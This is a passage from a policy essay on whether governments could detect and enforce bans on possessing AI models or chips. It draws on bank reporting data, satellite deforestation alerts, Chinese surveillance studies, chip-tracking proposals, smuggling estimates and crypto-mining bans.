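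Suppose a tenth of the false alarms come from people like the film editor, who look like holders no matter how the software examines them. The second check removes 99 percent of the other false alarms but none of that tenth.

| | 1 million holders | 10,000 holders |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 950,000 | 9,500 |
| False alarms | 2,490,000 | 2,499,900 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 28% | 0.4% |
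| Share after an independent second check | 97% | 28% |
| Share if a tenth of false alarms always pass | 78% | 3% |

When 10,000 holders remain, about 270,000 innocent people still look guilty after the second check. A third check of the same kind would clear very few of them.

Bostrom suggests a version of the second check done by people. When the software flagged something, the system would send an anonymized copy of the recording to 100 random citizens, and would pass it to the authorities only if at least ten thought it needed investigating. This would guard against a careless or malicious officer. It would help less when the recording itself is misleading, because the citizens would tend to make the same mistake.

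The software in the example also misses 50,000 of the first million holders. Running it again would find nearly all of them if it missed them by chance. But if it missed them because they leave few traces, it would keep missing them, and the state would need another source of information.

An inspector who examines the computer itself makes different mistakes from software that reads records, so an inspection would be a much better second check. But inspections would take far more time, and carrying out 2.5 million of them to find 9,500 holders would mean searching many innocent people's homes.

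### Suspicious activity reports

American banks already run an alert system on this scale. They have to send the Treasury a suspicious activity report when they suspect a transaction involves a crime, and a separate report for any customer who moves more than $10,000 in cash in a day. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million suspicious activity reports, up from 4.3 million three years earlier, and 21.5 million cash reports.

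The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* provides rare data on how often bank alerts lead to follow-up by law enforcement. It surveyed 19 large American banks about their work in 2017. They reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. At the banks that kept track, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4 percent of those reports. These figures suggest that roughly one alert in 600 led an investigator to contact the bank. To comply with anti-money-laundering rules, the 19 banks employed more than 14,000 people and spent about $2.4 billion, or $150 per alert, though some of the money went to other duties.

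The other alerts were not all false alarms, since investigators may have ignored a correct report or used it without contacting the bank. The institute also lobbies for large banks, which would like to file fewer reports. Its figures for sanctions screening are more extreme and easier to interpret. When banks compared customers and payments with the government's list of sanctioned people and companies, the median rate of true matches was 0.00004 percent, or one in 2.5 million. Some banks found no true matches among their customers.

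It is less clear how many of the reports anyone reads. Sources told BuzzFeed News that most suspicious activity reports are never read. McKenzie's figure of 99.99 percent unread can't be right, because it would mean that officials read only about 480 a year. The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found in *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) that law enforcement agencies opened reports of just one type, about customers splitting up transactions to stay below reporting thresholds, more than 450,000 times a year. The GAO has better figures for the cash reports. Agencies used FinCEN's main portal to open about 5.4 percent of those filed from 2014 to 2023. Some agencies also use their own systems, and opening a report doesn't always mean reading it.

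McKenzie's figure is wrong, but his larger point still holds. He asks why the government wouldn't read every report now that it has software that can read. If each report is 2,000 tokens long, a model could read a year's worth for less than $1,000 at Patel's price, and a model a hundred times as expensive could do it for less than $100,000. According to the IRS, the American tax agency, teams of investigators in 94 federal court districts currently meet regularly to choose which reports to pursue. Software could do the first round of that sorting at very little cost.

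AI might not produce many more good cases from banks' reports of suspected crimes. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that law enforcement agencies usually do not track how useful the reports are, so banks get little feedback on which of their suspicions were right. Software trained on the same records would also have trouble learning what a good report looks like. Thomson Reuters, which sells compliance products, expects banks' use of AI to increase the number of reports sharply. A bank risks a penalty for failing to report a crime, so it has good reason to report anything doubtful and let the government decide what to investigate.

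Thresholds that stay fixed for decades also increase the number of reports to check. The $10,000 threshold for reporting cash transactions dates from 1972. The GAO calculates that if it had risen with inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and banks would have filed at least 90 percent fewer of these reports in every year since 2014. A ban that defined suspicious hardware or downloads by a fixed size would likewise produce more reports as ordinary computers improved.

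Investigators seem to get more out of these records by looking up people they already suspect than by using them to find new suspects. Agencies searched the database 63.9 million times in the 2025 fiscal year, according to FinCEN. When the IRS opened a criminal investigation, some kind of report on the main suspect already existed in 88.6 percent of cases, but only 11.7 percent of investigations had started from one. Police also asked banks across the country about 6,883 named suspects that year, and the banks found 64,259 matches.

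The false-alarm arithmetic helps explain why looking people up works better. Suppose the police seize a dealer's list of 20,000 customers, 5,000 of whom hold a banned model. If they run the same software on this list instead of the whole country, it produces 4,750 true alerts and 150 false ones, so about 97 percent of the alerts are true without any second check. A ban on AI chips would start with a similar advantage, because few organisations buy the chips and the manufacturers know who their first customers are.

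## What happened where detection was automated

The costs and error rates above are mostly estimates for systems that nobody has built. Better evidence comes from cases where a government fairly suddenly became able to detect violations that had been hard to find. None of these cases involved a ban on AI, and several relied on simple image comparison or chemical sensors, but they show what states did with the new information.

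### Satellite alerts in the Brazilian Amazon

The best-studied case is deforestation in Brazil. The Brazilian Amazon covers about 4.2 million square kilometres, and Brazilian officials have said more than 90 percent of the clearing there is illegal. In the early 2000s the federal environmental agency, Ibama, relied on its own intelligence and an anonymous hotline to find clearings. By the time officers arrived, the people responsible had often finished clearing the land and taken their machinery away.

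In 2004 Brazil's space agency, INPE, introduced DETER, a system that compares satellite pictures of the same place on different dates and issues an alert wherever forest has disappeared. Ibama uses the alerts to decide where to send officers. At first INPE produced alert maps every two weeks, and from 2011 it processed images every weekday. Faster alerts mattered because officers could seize or destroy a tractor only if it was still there, and losing a tractor hurt the owner immediately.

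Deforestation fell by nearly 85 percent in less than a decade, but Brazil adopted other conservation policies and crop prices changed over the same period. *DETER-ing Deforestation in the Amazon* (Assunção, Gandour and Rocha, 2023) uses differences in cloud cover to isolate the effect of enforcement. DETER could not detect clearings under cloud, so unusually cloudy municipalities got fewer alerts and fewer visits from Ibama, however much forest people were cutting down.

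"DETERring Deforestation in the Amazon" compared 521 municipalities from 2006 to 2016, using the number of deforestation fines to measure how active Ibama was. When a municipality's cloud cover was one standard deviation above normal for the year, it received almost a quarter fewer fines, and it lost more forest the year after. The paper estimates that increasing enforcement by half cuts deforestation by 25 percent. Simply comparing fines with clearing would have shown no effect, because Ibama sends more officers to places where people clear more forest.

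The method seems sound. Cloud cover had no such effect before DETER existed, which suggests that clouds mattered because they blocked the alerts. But the estimate is imprecise. Given the margin of error Assunção and colleagues report, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 2 to 48 percent.

They also simulated weaker enforcement. People cleared 69,500 square kilometres from 2007 to 2016. They would have cleared 338,000 with no enforcement, and 279,000 if fines had stayed at the level and pattern of 2002 to 2004, before DETER. By these figures, enforcement after DETER saved more than four times as much forest as the older kind would have. The simulation can't separate the effect of better targeting from that of Ibama issuing more fines, and it assumes that each extra fine has the same effect.

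INPE and Ibama had combined budgets of about $6.85 billion over the period, or roughly $25,000 for each square kilometre saved. The true cost was lower because both agencies also did other work. Satellite images are probably the smaller part of the cost of a system like this, since someone still has to travel to the clearing.

It is unclear why enforcement worked. It may have deterred people from clearing land, or it may have taken away the machines they needed to do it. The second explanation would not apply to model files, which are easy to replace.

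### When the alerts continued and enforcement weakened

Brazil later came close to the test proposed earlier, in which one enforcement limit changes and the others stay roughly the same. After Jair Bolsonaro became president at the start of 2019, DETER kept issuing alerts, but his government added a conciliation stage before Ibama could impose a fine. Human Rights Watch's Brazil director said the conciliation hearings either did not take place or took too long, according to Mongabay's *Government inaction sees 98% of deforestation alerts go unpunished in Brazil* (2022). Ibama issued 56 percent fewer infraction notices in 2020 than in 2018, while deforestation rose by 47 percent.

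From January 2019 to July 2021, Ibama acted on 2 percent of deforestation alerts in the Amazon region, covering 5 percent of the cleared area, according to BVRio's *Report analyses actions on deforestation alerts in Brazil*. MapBiomas, a Brazilian mapping project, found that federal agencies had acted on 2.17 percent of alerts nationwide up to March 2022, covering 13.1 percent of the cleared area. Ibama evidently concentrated on the larger clearings.

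None of these percentages has a comparable figure from before 2019, and Ibama may never have visited the sites of most alerts, even when deforestation was falling. The drop in infraction notices is better evidence that enforcement weakened, but it doesn't prove that weaker enforcement caused all of the extra clearing. People may have cleared more land because they expected the new government to approve.

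Deforestation peaked at 13,038 square kilometres in 2021, according to Argus Media's *Brazil's Amazon deforestation lowest since 2012* (2025). President Lula da Silva took office in January 2023, and the area under DETER alerts in the Amazon halved that year. Annual deforestation fell to 5,796 square kilometres in the year to July 2025, half the 2022 level (Government of Brazil, 2025). INPE's *Estimativa de desmatamento na Amazônia Legal para 2026 é de 3.335 km²* (2026) estimates 3,335 square kilometres for the year to July 2026, about a quarter of the 2021 figure and the lowest since records began in 1988. Neves's *Desmatamento cai ao menor nível desde 1988 na Amazônia e no Cerrado* (2026) also reports this record low.

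Brazil's environment ministry credits the fall in deforestation to stronger enforcement, more satellite monitoring and better coordination, according to AP's *Brazil’s Amazon deforestation falls 11% even as fires surge to record levels* (2025). Ane Alencar, science director at the Amazon Environmental Research Institute, said the fall in the first half of 2026 showed that political will had prevailed, according to Mongabay's *Amazon deforestation falls to 10-year low in first half of 2026* (2026). The ministry has an interest in praising its own work, and nobody has yet separated these causes the way the cloud study did for the earlier period. The official measure also counts only land cleared completely or almost completely, so it leaves out forest that fires damaged but did not destroy.

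Brazil had satellite alerts the whole time that deforestation fell, rose and fell again. The alerts did little unless the government wanted to act on them. But because the system had kept running, the next government could use it immediately. Bostrom's worry about surveillance that a later government can turn on also applies here, though in this case most people would welcome the result.

### Illegal gold mines in Colombia

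The economist Santiago Saavedra ran an experiment on the same problem in Colombia. He used a computer model to predict from satellite images where people were mining gold illegally, and randomly divided municipalities into four groups. He told the local government about the suspected mines in the first group, the national government in the second, both in the third, and nobody in the fourth.

Saavedra found in *Illegal activity's response to revealing its existence* that illegal mining fell by 11 percent in and around the places he disclosed but rose in places he had not, leaving a net reduction of 7 percent. He says the effect was fairly similar whoever received the information.

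The results varied depending on which authorities were informed. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Examining the Response to Revealing the Existence of Illegal Mining in Colombia*, mining fell by about 15 percentage points when only national authorities knew and by about 8 when both national and local authorities did. Telling more officials is unlikely to have made the policy less effective, so much of this difference is probably noise. Mining in distant areas rose by 6 points when only local authorities knew, and by less than 3 when only national authorities did. A local government can push miners out of places it knows about, but it may have less reason to care where they go next.

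Innovations for Poverty Action adds that a system like this depends on officials trusting the source and using its information. A contributor to the World Bank's Development Impact blog makes the same point, having found that giving regulators information had no measurable effect on illegal fishing. Better information about where fishing boats are won't stop them if the patrol boat has no fuel. The contributor usually could not observe what the regulators did, so could not tell whether they had ignored the information or acted on it without success.

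### Automatic air monitors in China

While officials in Brazil and Colombia received information about other people's violations, China's central government used automation to check on its own officials. City governments reported local air pollution to Beijing and had a reason to understate it. From 2014 the central government replaced their reports with automatic monitors that sent readings directly.

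*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared reported pollution just before and just after the switch to automated monitoring. Different places switched on different days, which allowed 654 separate comparisons. There was no reason for the air to get suddenly dirtier on the day a monitor went live, so a jump in the figures would mostly reflect what the earlier reports had left out.

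Reported levels of PM10, a common measure of fine dust and soot, rose by 35 percent immediately and stayed higher. If the new figures were accurate, the old ones had left out about a quarter of the pollution. Greenstone and colleagues found more underreporting in cities that were poorer or had dirtier air. Better equipment could explain some of the jump, but it would not obviously explain that pattern by itself. People also searched online more often for face masks and air filters afterwards, so the new figures evidently reached the public.

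This is a partial exception to the idea that automated monitoring helps only with missing information, because it also reduced the problem of disloyal staff. Local officials could no longer change the numbers before they reached Beijing. A state enforcing a possession ban could likewise use software to detect inspectors who ignore leads or always clear the same company. But the Chinese study measured honesty in reporting, and it does not show that the monitors made the air cleaner, which would have required somebody to close or clean up the sources of pollution.

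### A banned gas and undeclared swimming pools

CFC-11, a gas that damages the ozone layer, was used mainly to make insulating foam. An international treaty banned almost all production from 2010. In 2018 scientists using air samples from remote stations reported that global emissions had risen by about a quarter since 2012, so someone was making it again. The following year another team used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

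The air samples could identify the region the gas came from but not the factories. Investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found Chinese foam makers who admitted using the gas, and the Chinese government inspected factories and prosecuted some producers. By 2019 emissions had fallen to about their level before the increase. This is the largest success among these cases and the only one that crossed a border. Foreign scientists could expose the violation without China's help, but they needed the Chinese government to shut down the producers. Enforcement was probably easier because foam makers had lawful substitutes and the government had little to gain from protecting small firms that embarrassed it abroad.

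The French tax authority used AI to find undeclared swimming pools, because homeowners with pools owe more property tax. Starting with a trial in nine of the country's departments, it had software look for pools in aerial photographs and compared the results with its property records. By August 2022 it had found more than 20,000 undeclared pools and expected about €10 million in extra tax, or roughly €500 a pool. Early versions of the software were wrong about 30 percent of the time, partly because they mistook solar panels for pools.

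A 30 percent error rate was tolerable because a tax official could check the picture, and a wrongly accused owner could show that there was no pool. The authority also already knew who owned the land and could send that person a bill. Almost all the work was in finding the pools, which fits premise 2. A state that wants a laptop's contents has much more left to do after an alert.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

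The closest evidence on political control comes from Chinese cities, where police have bought large amounts of facial-recognition software. A 2018 police contract in Heilongjiang province called for a system covering at least 30 million people. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined procurement records like this one with news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020.

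Places with more unrest bought more facial recognition in the following quarter, which makes it hard to tell whether the software reduces unrest. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at weather that makes protest more likely, especially when people are protesting elsewhere in the country. They tested whether that weather led to less unrest in places where the police had already bought more of the software.

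Where the police had one standard deviation more facial recognition, weather conducive to unrest had about a quarter less effect on it. Where they had more of both the software and high-resolution cameras, the effect was smaller by at least half. Cameras alone made no detectable difference, and neither did AI bought by other parts of local government, such as hospitals and schools. After buying facial recognition, police departments also hired fewer people, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks.

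The evidence is suggestive but weaker than a randomised experiment. The weather was outside anyone's control, but the police chose how much software to buy, and they may have tightened control in other ways at the same time. In the simplest version of the analysis, the reduction of a quarter is not statistically significant by the usual standard, though it becomes significant when population is added to the model. Beraja and colleagues do not think that China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

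A follow-up from August 2026, *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, reaches a similar conclusion with much more detailed data. It used software to find surveillance cameras in 8.2 million street-view images and matched them to 136,330 protests. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Cameras on their own reduced protest only within about 200 metres, and some protests seem to have moved to places 200 to 400 metres away. The total number of cameras in a city had no reliable effect on protest.

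The study's explanation is that people avoid cameras they can see, whereas facial recognition lets the police identify organisers and stop them before a protest grows. If that is right, Nagin's view that police deter mainly by being visible may not apply to automated surveillance. The deciding factor was matching a record to a named person, provided that the police then visited that person. However, the city-level result is only a correlation, and protest organisers have to contact other people, whereas someone who keeps a model on a disk does not.

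### How much changed, and where violators went

The measured effects were mostly moderate. A 50 percent increase in enforcement reduced deforestation by about a quarter, and the Colombian alerts reduced illegal mining by 7 percent on balance. CFC-11 is the exception, but that case involved a limited number of producers under worldwide pressure. Violations did not stop completely in any of these cases.

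Moderate effects could be enough to enforce a ban on AI chips. If alerts and inspections removed a quarter of the banned chips each year and the owners could not replace them, fewer than a third would be left after four years. The same reduction would achieve very little for model files, because holders can copy them again.

Some violators moved. In Colombia, the net effect was a third smaller once Saavedra counted mining elsewhere, and protests in China seem to have shifted by a block or two. In Brazil, the evidence is mixed. In a 2019 version of their study, Assunção and colleagues found that clearing in neighbouring areas did not explain their results. But in 2023, alerts halved in the Amazon and rose by 43 percent in the Cerrado, the savanna to the south and east, according to Brasil de Fato. Some of that rise may have been displacement, and some probably reflects weaker legal limits,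 since Brazil's forest law is strictest in the Amazon. Clearing in the Cerrado has since fallen as well, by 24 percent in the latest year.

Changes of method are harder to measure. A single point in DETER's original images covered about six hectares, so people could avoid an alert by clearing smaller patches, and a study that relied on alerts alone would miss that clearing. The cloud study avoided this problem by measuring deforestation with separate, much sharper images. Anyone evaluating a possession ban would similarly need a count of holders that didn't come from the monitoring system. Otherwise, a fall in alerts could mean either that people had given up their models or that they had learned what set off the software.

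Detection had its effect through people who acted on it. Brazil shows this most clearly, because enforcement changed while the alerts continued. Software might eventually replace reluctant officials too. The Chinese police departments that hired fewer officers are a small step in that direction, and Queensland's speed cameras go further, since a photograph can lead to a fine with little human work. But a government that doesn't want to enforce a rule can switch off automatic fines as easily as Bolsonaro's government delayed ordinary ones.

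### Why a file or a chip is harder to find

Most of these systems looked for something large and fixed that anyone could detect from outside. The table compares those targets with what a possession ban would cover.

| What the state looks for | Detectable from outside? | Can the holder move it? | What links it to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared forest | Yes, from orbit | No | Whoever uses the land, though ownership is often unclear |
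| Illegal gold mine | Yes, from orbit | The miners can leave, but not with the pit | People and machines at the site |
| Swimming pool | Yes, from the air | No | Property records |
| CFC-11 production | Yes, from hundreds of kilometres away | Production can shift to another site | Factory inspections |
| Protester | Yes, in public places | Yes | A face and a database of faces |
| Large AI data centre | Usually | Only slowly | Company and construction records |
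| One AI chip in a home | Not by looking | Yes, in a car | Sales records, if they exist |
| Model file on a disk | No | Yes, in hours over a network | Nothing in the file itself |

Satellite alerts also depend on change. DETER compares two pictures and reports differences, so a patch cleared years ago produces no new alert. Similarly, storing a model downloaded before the ban changes nothing that an outsider could observe, though the download itself may have left a record. Running the model or buying hardware for it does create changes that an outsider could observe.

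A possession ban would be easier to enforce than Brazil's forest law in one respect. Ibama had to arrive while the tractors were still working, but someone who keeps a banned chip commits the offence every day until they get rid of it, so investigators could take months over a case. The extra time helps less with model files, because a holder who hears that an inspection is coming can delete a file much faster than anyone can remove a tractor from the forest.

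Checking an alert about a model file is also far more intrusive. A French official could confirm a pool from a photograph, and an Ibama officer could see from a helicopter that the trees were gone, but an investigator has to examine somebody's computer to confirm that they have a model file. A large data centre is much more like the forest, because it is a big building that stays in place and an inspector can visit it without entering anyone's home.

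## Finding chips through purchases and power use

Premise 4 is that possessing a model or a chip leaves traces that monitoring can detect. For chips, the best traces are sales records, because every AI chip comes from one of a few manufacturers. If somebody bought a chip years ago and resold it, the state may have to look for the building that houses it or the electricity it uses.

### New chips

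Besides TSMC's factories and ASML's machines, an AI chip needs a kind of fast memory that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make. TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging step that joins this memory to the processor. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that, with so few suppliers, it is feasible to follow every new chip from the factory to a data centre. Inspectors could also check suppliers' records against each other. A chipmaker that reported making 100,000 chips but had bought memory for 120,000 would have to explain the difference.

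AI chips are also easier to find because they cost about $40,000 each, so most go to companies, which keep invoices, insure their equipment and often borrow to buy it. Monitoring is also cheap compared with the chips. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising Plan A, report that equipment to verify what a new data centre is doing would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to its cost.

A register that covered only new sales would include most of the world's AI computing power within a few years if growth stays fast. Demand for AI chips is surging and their performance is improving rapidly, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If total computing power doubled every year, for example, chips sold before the register opened would make up half of it after one year and an eighth after three. But those older chips would still run today's models, so a state that wanted to stop people from using those models would still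 have to find the chips.

### What the January 2026 rule requires

The American customer checks that Scott Alexander compares to Plan A are narrower than his account suggests. They come from *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office. The rule covers exports to China or Macau of Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100 with more memory, and of comparable or weaker chips. The bureau used to presume it would refuse these exports, but now considers each application separately.

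An applicant has to show, among other things, that:

- the buyer checks who its own customers are and keeps barred parties from using the chips remotely
- the buyer has adequate physical security
- an independent American laboratory will test the chips, or a sample from each batch, before export
- shipments of the product to China and Macau will be no more than half of those to American customers.

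The applicant must also list any remote users based in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose parent company is based in one of them.

*A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that the policy would allow Chinese buyers just under a million H200s. But the bureau expects only about 100 extra applications a year, so a few officials could read every application without help from AI.

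Applications are relatively easy to review, but Tang and Tran, of the Institute for Security and Technology, think the conditions will be difficult to audit once the chips are in China, where American officials have little leverage. The government also learns nothing from the rule about chips that stay in the United States. A company in Ohio can buy H200s without an export licence, so a domestic possession ban would need a separate register.

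### Checking where a chip is

A sales record identifies only the first buyer, who can resell or move the chips. Location verification would let a regulator check where a chip is after the sale. In the most favoured version, a server at a known place sends the chip a signal and times the reply. A signal travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes six milliseconds, the chip is at most about 600 kilometres away. Using servers in several places narrows down the area. According to Tang and Tran, early prototypes are accurate to within a few hundred miles, which is usually enough to identify a country but not a building.

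CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a report from September 2026, favours this method, with physical inspections to follow up leads. It finds the cost feasible but "non-trivial", and expects the system to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive. It also warns that the method has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. It recommends that a single body keep track of where every chip is supposed to be, even after several resales, which would be especially useful for a possession ban.

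Chipmakers have been less enthusiastic in public. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia's representatives privately told Congressman Bill Foster that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster, who co-sponsors the tracking bill, said Nvidia never put this in writing. But Nvidia had already developed software that reports which country a chip is in. In February 2026 the software appeared to work only on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100 and H200.

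Foster's bill, the Chip Security Act, would require exported AI chips to have a way to show whether anyone has diverted them. The Commerce Department could choose between timed signals, inspections and declarations by companies. A House committee passed a version in March 2026. According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), lawmakers were negotiating in mid-November over whether to include it in the annual defence bill, whose final text was due in December. Rehman objects that the inspections need only be periodic, when they should be random, and that the deadlines are too long. The Commerce Department would have up to a year after the bill became law to impose the requirement.

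Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip's location is weak evidence of who is using it. A chip in Singapore might serve an American company's customers or belong to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. This is a serious problem for export controls, which are meant to keep computing power from particular users. It matters less for a possession ban, because an unregistered chip would be illegal no matter who used it.

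### How many chips leak

Sales controls have not stopped smugglers from bringing AI chips into China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100 chip. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's AI computing power.

Indictments and investigative reporting document nearly 300,000 of these chips. The rest are estimated, which is why the range is so wide. An earlier paper put the number for 2024 alone at 10,000 to several hundred thousand, according to *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

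Trade records can reveal some of the smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At $40,000 each, that would be about 75,000 H100s, or fewer if the $3 billion also covers the other parts of the servers. Software could compare records like these continuously at almost no cost, but investigators would still need help from Malaysia or China to identify the buyers.

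The 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents are only about 3 percent of the world's AI chips, based on Koopmanschap and Barten's total. A consolidator trying to keep most of the world's computing power for itself could tolerate a leak of that size, even though the smuggled chips increased China's computing power by about half.

Better information might not have stopped much of the smuggling. The Bureau of Industry and Security has so few resources that cracking down on smuggling "has proved almost impossible", according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Location checks would give the bureau more leads, but someone would still have to investigate them. A ban inside one country would avoid some of these problems, because the same government would have authority over the sellers, the chips' holders and the police.

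### Chips already sold

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, divide enforcement into three tasks: tracking new chips, monitoring known facilities and finding unknown ones. They expect the first two to remain workable as the amount of hardware needed to break an agreement shrinks. Finding unknown facilities would fail first, because a small one looks like any other building.

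Koopmanschap and Barten start with Epoch AI's ownership data, which traces 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips, or 78 percent, to an owner. Another 1.12 million are somewhere in China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

That last figure is very uncertain. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice, which had inflated the "other" category by about a million H100-equivalents, about as many as might be missing in total.

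Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't establish where it is. Epoch AI has identified the facilities that house only 15 percent of the 20.2 million chips. It looked only for large sites it could confirm from permits, company documents and satellite images, so a government with legal powers should do much better. How much the public can learn also depends on the company. In early 2025, Epoch AI estimated that its separate database of AI clusters covered 43 percent of Meta's computing power, 10 percent of Amazon's cloud division's and none of Apple's.

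Satellites can find the largest unknown sites. A data centre's cooling equipment distinguishes it from other buildings, and the table shows how this changes with size.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Constant power draw | Cooling equipment | What else draws power like this |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Smelters, paper mills, chip factories, cryptocurrency mines |
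| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Large hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold stores |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | Ordinary air conditioning | Mid-sized businesses that run day and night |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 percent of very large commercial buildings have a cooling tower, compared with only 3 percent of other commercial buildings, so a row of towers beside a building this small looks unusual. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents needs only the kind of chillers found on hospitals and offices. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container and has no distinctive features.

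Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite surveillance as reliable above about 10 megawatts. The evidence for that limit is thin, because it comes from one analysis, in which software recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones in the sample. They acknowledge that this does not establish the smallest site anyone could find, and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better. They add that nobody can fully rule out a deliberately hidden facility with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents.

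The study also leaves out consumer graphics cards, ordinary processors, and legal and commercial obstacles, and it doesn't cover what happens after detection. It was designed for agreements about training powerful AI, where the largest sites matter most. The sizes in the table are less encouraging for a possession ban, because twenty to forty H100s are enough to run Kimi K3.1 Pro at a useful speed. At about a kilowatt each, they would draw 20 to 40 kilowatts, well below the smallest site in the table.

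### What an electricity meter can show

Chips that are training a model usually run day and night, so a training site uses a lot of electricity at an almost constant rate. Most shops and offices use much less at night than during the day. Electricity companies already meter their customers, so where the law allowed it, software could identify everyone with high, steady use at very little cost. But many of those customers would have nothing to do with AI.

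The United States has 137 known cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, according to official figures that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. A list of large, constant electricity users would include these sites, along with smelters and chemical plants. Inspectors could still visit everyone on the list if the threshold were 10 megawatts, but at 100 kilowatts it could include millions of businesses.

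Suppose that a million American businesses use about 100 kilowatts around the clock and that 1,000 of them have an unregistered cluster. An inspector who checked one of these businesses at random each day would need about 1,000 working days, or more than four years, for each cluster found. A second source of information would narrow the search a great deal. Cold stores normally use power all night, but an office that did so, and whose owner had once bought AI chips, would be worth a visit.

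Even when a building is clearly full of computers, power use alone does not show whether they are training AI or running climate simulations, molecular models or financial calculations (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would produce false alarms. Software has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but it used detailed measurements from inside the computers, which only a cooperative owner would provide.

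Ansari's example of a distinctive load is BLOOM, a large open language model whose training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. By Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis, an outsider could not have told the site apart from a mid-sized business.

A home computer is even harder to identify. An average American household uses roughly 29 kilowatt-hours of electricity a day. If a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card draws 500 watts while running a model, two hours of use a day adds one kilowatt-hour, or about 3 percent. Playing a demanding game on the same computer for two hours would use about as much. Heating, cooking and the weather cause much larger changes in electricity use from one day to the next. Keeping a model on a disk without running it adds nothing.

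An H100 running constantly in a home would be more noticeable. It would draw about a kilowatt, or 24 kilowatt-hours a day, nearly doubling an average household's electricity use. An electric car driven about 80 miles a day would add about as much. If the owner used the chip for only an hour or two a day, it would be as hard to pick out as the graphics card.

### Bans on cryptocurrency mining

Bans on cryptocurrency mining are the closest test so far of whether a state can find unauthorised computers that use a lot of power. Bitcoin miners run specialised machines that compete to earn new coins by adding entries to the currency's public ledger. A machine earns nothing while it is off, so most run constantly, which should make miners easier to find than people who use an AI model occasionally.

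China began shutting down its Bitcoin miners in May and June 2021. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which estimates where Bitcoin mining takes place, put China's share of the world total at 44 percent in May and zero in July and August. Its estimate was back up to 22 percent in September and was 21 percent in January 2022, second only to the United States.

The zero was probably never accurate. Cambridge relied on data from companies that pool miners' work, which showed where machines appeared to be. Its researchers doubted that so much equipment could have gone and come back within weeks, and thought many miners had continued throughout. But the crackdown had a large effect. The computing power of the whole Bitcoin network, which anyone can estimate from its public ledger, fell by about half between May and early July 2021. It recovered by the end of the year, largely because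 miners set up in other countries.

China's remaining miners, with a fifth of the world total, were probably using 2 to 3 gigawatts of electricity at the time, about as much as two or three million H100s would draw. They kept operating even though China has state-owned electricity grids and a powerful police force. China still had about 14 percent of the world total in October 2025, according to Hashrate Index, which collects data on the mining industry.

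These figures don't show whether officials failed to find the miners or found them and left them alone because local power producers earned money from them. In the second case, better analysis of electricity records would have made little difference.

Iran's experience was similar. From 2019 it licensed miners and charged them more for electricity, but subsidised power made unlicensed mining very profitable. In May 2021, during a series of blackouts, President Hassan Rouhani banned all mining for four months and said that about 85 percent of it was unlicensed. The state electricity company offered rewards for information, and the next month police seized 7,000 machines from an abandoned factory in Tehran. Those machines could have drawn around 10 megawatts, the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect a site to be easy to find. In 2025 an official at Tehran's electricity distributor said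 that more than 95 percent of machines were still unlicensed.

Both governments had a strong reason to enforce the rules, and Iran badly needed the electricity. The cases suggest that a ban can quickly drive out large operators who have somewhere else to go, while many others continue for years. Miners had an unusually strong incentive to keep operating, because they earned money every hour they ran. A company that depended on income from selling access to a banned model would have a similar incentive, but most people who keep a model for their own use would not.

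### When less hardware is enough

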